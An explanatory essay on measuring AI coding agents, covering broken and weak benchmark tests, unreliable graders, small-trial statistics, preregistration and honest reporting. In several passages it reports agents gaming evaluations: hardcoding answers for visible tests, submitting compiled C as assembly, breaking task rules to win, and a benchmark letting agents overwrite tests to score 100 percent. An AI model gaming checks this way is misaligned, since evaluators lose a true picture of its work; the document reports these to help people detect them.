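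Endoh's comparisons within a single language are the cleanest, because only the type checker changes. The checker made Python 1.6 to 1.7 times slower, depending on the stage, and Ruby 2.0 to 3.2 times slower.

The times record how long an agent took to make the visible tests pass, which is not the same as building everything in the specification. If programs in some languages left out more than programs in others, part of the gap in times comes from unfinished work. Neither Endoh nor Luu reports whether this happened.

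Part of the gap also comes from starting in an empty folder. Endoh pointed out that some languages need configuration files for a new project, while Ruby, Python and JavaScript needed only one program file. In the first stage, Perl, OCaml and Lua took 81 to 96 seconds, compared with 36 for JavaScript. In the second stage, when the project already existed, they took 46 to 47 seconds, compared with JavaScript's 45. The broken test may also have slowed some early runs. Endoh published the result of every run, so someone could check this.

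A reader asked why Elixir was missing, and another replied that it should be the best, citing Tencent's benchmark, where it ranked first. Endoh had tried Elixir twice, and the runs cost $0.71 and $1.20, compared with $0.38 for each of two Ruby runs. That put Elixir near the bottom, and Endoh called its performance "completely inadequate" in this benchmark. But two runs of a single task are no better a guide to Elixir in general than Tencent's result is.

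The trial shows that, in March 2026, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 passed these tests for a small Git clone fastest and most cheaply in Ruby, Python and JavaScript, but it can't show which languages lead to more correct programs.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

Established benchmarks have scoring faults too. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) searched SWE-bench for patches that had passed the tests without fixing the problem. They had GPT-4o write extra tests, at an average cost of $1.60 per task, and ran them on the project with the human fix and then with the agent's patch. When the results differed, two of the researchers checked by hand whether the original tests were too weak.

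One task asked for a curve-fitting function that could handle missing values in its two inputs, x and y. The original test covered only data in which x and y were missing from the same rows. One agent's patch passed the benchmark, but it removed the missing values from x and y separately. If only x had a gap, the two lists ended up with different lengths and the function stopped with an error.

Yu and colleagues found 36 tasks with tests this weak in Lite and Verified, two subsets of SWE-bench. The scoring program, which searched the printed output to determine which tests had passed, also misread some test names, for example when a name and its result were on different lines. More than half the tasks in each subset had such errors in their records.

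In total, 345 wrong patches had counted as passes. Correcting the scores changed the rank of 41 percent of the entries on the Lite leaderboard and 24 percent on Verified, where the agent in second place moved up to share first. Twenty-six of the tasks with weak tests were in Verified, even though OpenAI had hired 93 professional developers to screen its tasks. The extra tests reveal only the errors they trigger, so other wrong patches may still count as passes.

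Short problems have the same weakness. *Edit, But Verify* (Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur, 2026) cites a 2023 study that added tests to HumanEval. The pass rates of several leading models fell by 19 to 29 percent, and some models changed places in the ranking.

One study examined two benchmarks in which a model edits existing code as instructed. One of them, EDIT-Bench, has 108 problems taken from requests developers made in their code editors. The median problem has four tests, and 14 problems have only one. On the typical problem, the tests execute only 40 percent of the program's lines.

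One problem requires adding dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a neural network during training. The tests count the dropout layers, so an AI model that adds them but also changes the network's other settings by mistake still passes. Among the problems whose tests covered the edited lines poorly, 59 percent had tests that would miss unwanted changes elsewhere in the program.

Tests with low coverage can still be adequate. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur examined 39 problems whose tests ran less than three quarters of the edited lines. For 35 of them, the test writers seemed to have had a reason for the low coverage, such as checking only the final output. Only the other four had plainly inadequate tests. Measuring coverage is a quick way to find suspicious tests, but someone then has to read them.

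### Tests that reject correct programs

EDIT-Bench has 15 problems that none of the 40 models tested by its developers solved. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur read the answers of the 12 strongest models and traced the failures on 11 of these problems to faults in the benchmark. One test expects a program to confirm that 5 equals 1² + 1² + 1² + 2², but the sum is 7. The test marked seven models wrong for correctly answering that the two aren't equal. Another test searches a program's text for one way of recording an error and rejects the way Python's developers recommend. In a third problem, the test environment never copied a file the program needed, so even a correct answer would fail.

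Faults like these make a benchmark look harder than it is. They can also favor one condition if a particular model or language happens to produce the style the test expects.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that a task no agent ever passes is probably broken rather than very hard. Its example is a Terminal-Bench task that asked for a script without naming the file, although the tests expected it at a particular location. Its rule is that the task description must make clear everything the grader checks.

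That rule has a drawback, because a description can grow until it contains much of the solution. On its page for *Senior SWE-Bench*, Snorkel AI compares a bug report from that benchmark with one from SWE-Bench Pro. The SWE-Bench Pro report runs to 5,888 characters and specifies functions with their inputs and outputs, while the Senior SWE-Bench report has 549 characters and reads like a message from a colleague. The short version is closer to how people ask for help, but it leaves the programmer free to choose names and structure, so tests written in advance may call names that the solution doesn't use.

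Senior SWE-Bench deals with this by using AI models in its scoring. For new features, an agent follows an expert's instructions to write tests that fit each solution. Other models then grade the code's quality. A solution is a "tasteful solve" only if it passes six checks: the prewritten tests, the adapted tests, a list of criteria for the task, a size limit, a check against the project's conventions, and a comparison with an expert's solution.

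### A limit at 122 lines

Luu examined this benchmark in *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*. The size limit rejects any solution at least twice as long as the expert's. On one task, the expert's solution had 61 lines. GLM-5.2's had 121 and passed, but it would have failed with one more line.

The limit is even stricter for small fixes. On an Elixir task, the expert changed a single line, which counts as two (one deleted and one added), so a solution could have at most three changed lines. Opus 4.7 made what looks like the same change but spread it over several lines for readability, and failed. Opus 4.8 kept it on one line and passed. Luu doesn't program in Elixir, but the expert's code and Opus 4.7's differ only in layout.

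A pass mark like this throws away information. Luu suggests a gradual score instead, such as

$$\frac{2R^2}{R^2 + N^2}$$

where $R$ is the length of the expert's solution and $N$ the length of the agent's. A solution of the same length scores 1. With an expert solution of 61 lines, 121 lines score 0.405 and 122 score 0.400, so one line more or less hardly matters.

Luu admits that any such formula is arbitrary and that someone still has to decide how to combine it with the other scores, but a cutoff at twice the length is arbitrary too. A cutoff makes sense when the real requirement has one, such as a page that must load within two seconds. Otherwise, a tester can record the number and see whether two tools are far apart or close together on opposite sides of a cutoff.

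### AI graders

An AI model that grades code varies between runs for the same reasons as one that writes it. Luu had a coding agent repeat Senior SWE-Bench's AI grading ten times on the same published solutions from GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8. The verdict differed from the official one in 23 percent of gradings. Most of the disagreement came from the comparison with the expert's solution, where 32 percent of verdicts flipped. Verdicts flipped 5 percent of the time in the check against the project's conventions and 3 percent of the time for the list of task criteria.

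Some of the 23 percent may not be random. Luu's agent identified the official grader as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and used that model, while Snorkel AI describes a panel that averages Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. If the official verdicts came from the panel, part of the 23 percent reflects the change of grader. Luu doesn't report how often the ten regradings disagreed with each other, which would separate random variation from the effect of changing graders.

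Switching the grader to GPT-5.6 Sol cut the number of solutions counted as tasteful by more than half for both models. No test shows which grader is right, and pass rates from different graders aren't comparable.

Random grading errors make real differences look smaller. Suppose a grader gives the wrong verdict on 20 percent of solutions, good and bad alike. A model that solves 40 percent of tasks will appear to solve 44 percent (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2), and one that solves 25 percent will appear to solve 35 percent. The gap shrinks from 15 points to 9. Detecting the smaller gap takes about 460 runs of each model instead of about 150, by the formula for run counts.

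Grading each solution three times and taking the majority verdict would cut that error rate from 20 to about 10 percent, if the errors are independent. It would not help if the grader is always too strict or is biased toward a certain style. To find those errors, a tester has to compare the grader's verdicts with human verdicts.

Senior SWE-Bench's leaderboard shows why small gaps are unreliable. When Luu looked at it, Opus 4.8 ranked above GPT-5.6 Sol. The later version has GPT-5.6 Sol ahead, 34.7 percent to 30.5 percent. An unpaired comparison would need nearly 2,000 runs of each model to reliably detect a gap of that size, and the benchmark has 100 tasks.

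### People as graders

Human graders can be unreliable too. *Towards A Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation using an LLM-as-a-Judge* reports poor agreement among people who judged by hand whether patches were valid, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.307 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed much more when they all used the same detailed list of criteria.

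The researchers then had a model draft the criteria for each bug, a human expert correct them, and another model apply them. On 115 patches for 48 bugs, the model's verdicts agreed substantially with the consensus of human developers. Much of the disagreement between graders, human or AI, may therefore come from vague criteria. Whether a booking site refuses a second booking for the same room and night has one answer, but graders asked whether its code is good must each decide what "good" means.

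In METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers reviewed AI patches and the original human fixes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. METR used the verdicts on the human fixes as a baseline, which matters because maintainers sometimes reject good work. If they accept 80 percent of the human fixes and 40 percent of the AI patches, the AI's acceptance rate is half the human one, a smaller gap than the 60 percent rejection rate suggests.

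Someone judging two booking sites can take the first precaution by having a colleague copy the sites into folders named 1 and 2 and keep secret which is which until the grading is over.

### Testing the set-up before the tools

Endoh ran the trial inside Docker, but a link from the first Go run still affected later runs, so the runs evidently shared a file system. Docker keeps runs from affecting each other only if each run gets a new container. It's also safer to score each program in a second clean container, which receives the finished program and an untouched copy of the tests. In Endoh's trial, the broken test would then have failed in every language, so the failure would not have looked like a weakness of Rust.

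Hidden tests make it harder for agents to pass with code that works only on the tests. In Luu's Pandoc experiment, some agents recognized test inputs and wrote the expected answers directly into their programs. Several reached 100 percent on the visible tests with code that was useless for other documents. Telling agents not to cheat didn't stop this, but telling them that a hidden set would decide their score lowered their results on the visible tests and raised them on the hidden ones.

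Wu and colleagues defend visible tests as realistic. Luu answers that programmers who rely on visible tests alone get brittle code that fails on real input. Both can be right, since a tester can let the agent work with one set of tests, as a programmer would, and score the result with a hidden set. The hidden tests should check only what the specification requires, or they will reject correct programs.

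Before any agent runs, the tester can run the tests on a program known to be correct. Luu ran one hard Zstandard test on the released Zstandard program, which failed it. The specification was ambiguous on that point. Only about 10 percent of agents had passed the test on the first try, and agents working in certain languages passed it more often. Luu removed the test, which would otherwise have appeared in the results as a difference between languages.

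Known-bad programs catch the opposite fault, tests that pass when they should fail. The simplest is an empty program, which should fail every test. A more demanding check is to break one feature of a working program at a time and confirm that at least one test fails each time. Running Endoh's checkout test on a Git clone that recorded the wrong parent would have exposed the error in the script at once, because the clone would have passed.

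AI graders need the same check, run several times. Snorkel AI runs its test-writing agent three times on the expert's solution and three times on an empty one, and discards the task unless all six verdicts are correct. Three runs can still miss an unreliable agent. One that wrongly rejects a good solution 10 percent of the time would accept it in all three runs about 73 percent of the time (0.9³). An empty solution is also the easiest bad solution to reject, so this check can't show whether the grader would reject one that is nearly right.

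Reading the failures usually reveals the remaining faults. Endoh had only three failures, and one of the logs contained the agent's complaint about the tests. Running the failing test by hand would have shown that the file was missing. Passes need reading too, especially the best ones, since the top scores in the flight-delay trial came from agents that broke the rules. In an early version of Luu's Zstandard experiment, the agents asked to write assembly wrote C instead, compiled it and submitted the compiler's output, which made assembly look about as good as the other languages.

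The tester should read logs from every condition. People tend to look for excuses when their favorite tool fails but not when its rival does, and each excuse they find raises the favorite's score. For the same reason, a tester who finds a fault should rescore every run in every condition, including the runs that passed.

Outsiders can do some of this reading if they have the material. According to NIST, the US standards agency, people in the SWE-bench community learned that agents could find solutions in a project's Git history, then used the benchmark's published logs to work out how much this flaw had affected the leaderboard. Luu could audit Endoh's trial because Endoh had published it in full. Luu did not publish the code for the Zstandard and Pandoc experiments, so outsiders can't audit those in the same way.

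## What a small trial can show, and how to run and report one

Small trials mislead most when someone uses them to rank tools or languages in general. They have other uses that need much less evidence.

### What one run can establish

One example is enough to show that something is possible. If an agent builds a working booking site once, later failures don't change the fact that it can. But a single success is consistent with any pass rate above 2.5 percent, so it doesn't show that the agent usually succeeds.

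One run can also expose a fault in a benchmark. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined τ-bench, in which agents handle customer requests such as changing airline tickets. In 38 percent of the airline tasks, the request cannot be granted, and the grader counts the task as solved if the booking stays unchanged. An agent that did nothing therefore scored 38 percent, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Another benchmark, SWE-Lancer, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite them without the password. It could substitute a test that always passes and score 100 percent without doing any of the work.

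Nobody needs to repeat these demonstrations, because each one is enough to refute the claim that a pass always means a solved task.

Few claims about coding tools are strict enough for one failure to refute them. One wrong refund refutes "this agent always calculates refunds correctly" but not "this is the best agent for refunds", because the best agent may also fail sometimes. A failure also counts against the agent only if the agent caused it. A missing file caused Endoh's two Rust failures, which had looked like evidence about Rust.

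### What a few runs can establish

A few runs are enough to show a difference that is very large compared with the variation between runs. In the first round of their flight-delay trial, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran each harness three times on the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. The runs with pi cost $0.05, $0.08 and $0.11. Those with Claude Code cost $1.21, $1.41 and $2.95, so its cheapest run cost 11 times as much as pi's most expensive one.

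Three passes against three failures would happen by chance 10 percent of the time, and the order of the six costs alone is no stronger evidence. A standard test that also uses the sizes of the costs, by comparing their logarithms, gives a probability of about one in a thousand if the logarithms roughly follow a bell curve. Six numbers are too few to confirm that, but the gap in costs is so large that the assumption hardly matters.

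Most of the gap came from prompt caching, which worked for only 2 to 11 percent of Claude Code's input on this model, compared with 96 to 97 percent on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through the same service. Three runs were enough to warn a team away from one combination of harness, model and service, but not to show that Claude Code is expensive in general.

A few runs can also show that an agent improves on what a team already has. In the main experiment, every run that kept to the rules beat the starting program, although the weakest did so by only 0.0007. But when the researchers scored the programs from their two larger experiments on flights from the following year, 33 of the 446 that kept to the rules did worse than the starting program.

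Keeping the best of several attempts is another good use of a few runs. At the prices in this trial, three attempts cost roughly $2 and ten cost roughly $8, not counting the time needed to check them for rule-breaking. The program a team keeps this way may be very good, but its score is weak evidence about the tool that wrote it.

A few runs can help plan a larger trial if the tester spreads them over several tasks. With three runs on each of five tasks, the tester can average the five variances to estimate the standard deviation. If the measurements follow a bell curve and vary about equally on every task, the chance that this estimate is less than half the true value is about 1 percent, compared with 22 percent for three runs on one task.

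### A trial with 120 runs

A team choosing a tool for its own code doesn't need to know which tool is best for programming in general. Suppose it draws 20 tasks at random from recent changes to its repository and runs two tools three times on each, for 120 runs in total.

For each task, the team subtracts one tool's pass rate from the other's, which gives 20 differences. The average of these is the estimated gap. Their standard deviation divided by √20 is its standard error, and this treats the three runs of a task as one cluster. How large the standard error will be depends on the two kinds of variation in the formula for splitting runs between tasks. If the true gap varies by 0.2 from task to task and single runs vary by 0.4, it is

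$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.2^2}{20} + \frac{2 \times 0.4^2}{20 \times 3}} \approx 0.086$$

The 95 percent interval therefore extends about 17 points on either side of the observed gap, and the trial can reliably detect only gaps of about 24 points or more. The table below compares this design with others. Its last column gives the chance that the better tool comes out ahead when the true gap is 10 points.

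| Tasks | Runs of each tool per task | Total runs | 95 percent interval | Gap detected 80 percent of the time | Better tool ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 40 | ±26 points | 38 points | 77% |
| 20 | 3 | 120 | ±17 points | 24 points | 88% |
| 60 | 1 | 120 | ±15 points | 22 points | 90% |
| 20 | 6 | 240 | ±13 points | 19 points | 93% |
| 40 | 3 | 240 | ±12 points | 17 points | 95% |

With the same number of runs, using 60 tasks instead of 20 gains little and requires preparing three times as many tasks. To detect a 10-point gap reliably, the team would need about 115 tasks and 690 runs.

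Suppose tool A passes 42 of its 60 runs and tool B passes 35. The gap is 12 percentage points, with an interval from −5 to 28, so the trial hasn't shown that A is better. But the team still has to choose a tool, and A is the more sensible choice.

The risk in choosing this way is small. If the true gap is 10 points, the team picks the worse tool in about 12 percent of such trials. If the gap is 5 points, it does so in about 28 percent, but the worse tool's pass rate is then only 5 points lower. The average loss is the gap multiplied by the chance of a wrong choice, and it is at most about 1.5 points of pass rate for any true gap. A trial can therefore be large enough to help a team choose a tool even if it is too small to support a public claim.

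This reasoning depends on the variation being about as large as in the example, the tools being otherwise equally attractive, and a mistake being easy to reverse. A team can usually cancel a monthly subscription and try the other tool, and it keeps learning from everyday use. Changing the language of a product after a year of work is much harder, so that decision is worth a larger trial.

The price of the runs depends mostly on the model. In the two larger flight-delay experiments, the average run cost $0.45 to $10.67 at list prices, depending on the harness and model. At those prices, 120 runs would cost $54 to $1,280. These figures leave out caching discounts, which would lower them, and the tokens models spend on reasoning, which would raise them. The DeepSWE runs that Conn used, which involved changes to real projects, cost about $3.40 each, or roughly $400 for 120. Preparing the tasks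 may cost more than running them, since 20 tasks at an hour each would take a programmer half a working week.

### Writing the plan first

The plan starts with the claim the trial will test and the smallest difference that would matter. By the numbers above, 120 runs would confirm a 10-point gap only about one time in five. A team that cares about a gap of that size can do more runs or decide in advance to choose a tool without claiming that it is better.

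Researchers call a plan that they file before an experiment a preregistration. Hermann, Hu and Mozer, in their tutorial *Experimental Design and Analysis for AI Researchers*, recommend it as protection against p-hacking, which means adjusting an experiment until it gives a significant result and then stopping. One of their examples is running ten versions and reporting the one that worked. They suggest two websites for filing a plan. AsPredicted lets people keep a plan private, and the Open Science Framework makes it public after some time. For a trial within a team, a dated file in the repository is enough. It might read:

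> We are 70 percent confident that tool B will pass more of our tasks than tool A. We will run each tool three times on 20 changes drawn at random from the last 60, at default settings. A run that crashes or reaches the two-hour limit counts as a failure. We will adopt the tool that passes more runs, unless it costs more than twice as much per run as the other.

The plan should include a rule for counting crashes, because it is tempting to choose one after seeing which tool crashed more. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka counted programs that crashed during scoring as failed attempts. They also reported their main results under four policies for excluding runs that broke the rules of the task. The gap between the highest and lowest average stayed between 0.0095 and 0.0098, so the choice of policy barely affected it.

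Writing down a prediction before a trial makes it harder to decide afterward that the result was obvious. The programmer who designed the Zstandard and Pandoc experiments wrote down several guesses beforehand. Among them were a guess, made with 95 percent confidence, that the supposed advantage of dynamic languages wouldn't hold up, and another, made with 60 percent confidence, that static languages would do somewhat better at the "ultra" effort setting. The programmer later judged the first guess right and the second probably wrong.

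Preregistration doesn't improve badly chosen tasks or faulty tests. It also doesn't prevent someone from filing several private plans and mentioning only the one that worked out. It shouldn't stop people from reporting unexpected results, as long as they label them. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka list how each of their results arose. For example, they planned the comparison of the larger and smaller model, but the pattern of which harness suited which model was exploratory because they noticed it in the data.

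### From the pilot to the scores

Next, the team fixes the settings it will hold constant. Jarmak lists the model version, the decoding settings (such as temperature), the exact prompts, the revision of the tasks and the repository, the tools and permissions the agent has, and the versions of the harness and the scoring program. If a provider doesn't offer a fixed model version, the team should record the dates of the runs.

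A pilot on two or three spare tasks, run before the real trial, is mainly for finding faults, so the strange results are the ones to examine. Zhu and colleagues point out that if agents always fail an easy task, the task may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard ones, there may be a shortcut. In test runs of CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on websites, agents passed one kind of attack every time. The attack was supposed to make the website contact a certain server, but the agents could contact it themselves. When the researchers closed this route, success rates fell by 10 percent.

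The pilot should also show that the agent uses whatever is being tested. Jarmak describes a task in which an agent worked for 41 turns without once calling the search tool the trial was meant to evaluate. The task had seemed suitable, but it could reveal nothing about the tool. A trial of instruction files has the same problem if the agent never opens them. Jarmak advises setting the rule for removing such tasks before looking at which condition did better. If the pilot leads to changes in the tasks or the scoring, its runs don't count toward the result.

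The 120 runs form 60 pairs, each with one run of each tool on the same task. The team can shuffle the pairs and toss a coin for each pair to decide which tool goes first. Then, if the provider changes a model halfway through, the change affects both tools about equally.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran their larger model a day after the smaller one, so an overnight change in the service could have explained the larger model's lead of 0.0091. They could check this against their first round, when the two models ran over the same hours and the larger one had a similar lead of 0.0075. A team with a single trial can't make that check, so it needs the shuffling.

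Scoring should be blind wherever a person makes a judgment. Hidden tests give the same result whoever wrote the code, but someone still has to decide whether a broken log counts as a crash or whether a strange solution is acceptable. A colleague should hide the tools' names until those decisions are final, and remove them from the commit messages, which coding agents often sign.

### Publishing every run

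Suppose 100 developers each run each of two tools three times on the same task, and both tools pass half the time. In about 3 percent of such trials, one tool will pass all three runs and the other will fail all three. The chance that at least one of the 100 developers sees this result is about 96 percent. Developers who got two passes against one are less likely to post their results, so readers hear mostly from those who got three against none, even though every number in those posts may be true.

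This is selective publication, and readers can't correct for it because they don't know how many trials there were. It also happens within a single trial when the tester reports only the best run, which Jarmak says "identifies the luckiest draw". The remedy is to publish every run, including failures and abandoned attempts, and to say how many other comparisons the tester tried.

Published research often falls short too. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 85 conference papers. Eighteen of them used OpenAI's models and shared their materials, but only five of those shared enough for someone else to run the study. None of the five reruns fully reproduced the original results. The paper also cites a survey of 572 code benchmarks, 64 percent of which reported results from a single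 pass.

The guidelines, which 22 researchers wrote, distinguish requirements from recommendations. A study must give the exact version of the model or tool, its configuration and the date of the runs. It must also explain why its measure suits the question, and "other people use it" is not a sufficient reason. It should repeat its runs, report how much they vary, justify the number of repeats and sort the failures into types. A study that uses commercial models should also include one with downloadable weights, so that others can repeat at least that part after a company withdraws its model. A team comparing two commercial products may reasonably skip this last item, but the others take little effort.

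Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers whether a benchmark's tasks require the skill they are supposed to test, whether a pass means the task was done successfully, and whether both are reported honestly. They applied it to ten well-known benchmarks. None met every reporting item, and the reports for eight didn't mention weaknesses in the benchmark's design or implementation.

A checklist can also help researchers describe the gaps in their own studies. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a study of whether agents can improve on published machine-learning results, goes through the checklist and names the lack of a comparison with human researchers as its main gap, so readers know not to use the scores to compare agents with people. Baltes and colleagues warn against listing general problems, such as randomness or contamination, without explaining how each one affects the study.

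A report on the 120-run trial can be short:

> From December 1 to 4, 2026, we ran tools A and B three times on each of 20 changes drawn at random from the last 60 in our repository. We list the versions and settings below. A passed our hidden tests in 42 of 60 runs and B in 35. The 95 percent interval for the difference in pass rate (A minus B) runs from −5 to 28 percentage points, so we can't say which tool is better. We had expected B to win. As planned, we adopted the tool that passed more runs, which was A. We made no other comparisons. The logs of all 120 runs and the pilot are in the attached folder.

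### Questions for a published claim

The claim "A is the best AI coding tool" in a post may have good evidence behind it. Readers can use the questions below to check, and the second column shows how much of the claim is still supported if the answer isn't in the post.

| Question | Without an answer, the claim shrinks to |
|---|---|
| What else did the tester try? | "A did better than one other tool." |
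| Which model, version and effort setting, and when? | "Some version of A did better than some version of B." |
| Which tasks, and who chose them? | "A did better on the jobs this person picked." |
| How many runs, and how much did they vary? | "A did better once." |
| What changed besides the tool? | "A did better, along with whatever else was different." |
| How did the tester judge the results, and did anyone check the tests? | "The tester counted more of A's results as successes." |
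| Did the tester choose the measure and number of runs beforehand? | "A looked better afterward, and someone should test it again." |
| Who gains if people believe it? | "A person who may have an interest in A reports that it did better." |
| How many trials went unpublished? | "A has come out ahead at least once." |

A trial run by someone with an interest in the result can still be right. Valim created Elixir and Endoh helps develop Ruby, and people who know a language well are often the ones willing to spend time testing it. But when the tester has an interest, a reader should look for the raw runs and for a repeat by someone with a different interest. Companies also choose which benchmarks to publish when they launch a model. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each led on a different benchmark in mid-2026, so either company could have published a table in which its own model won.

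Each question a post leaves unanswered weakens its evidence. If it answers none of them, it shows only that someone saw A do better than something else at least once.
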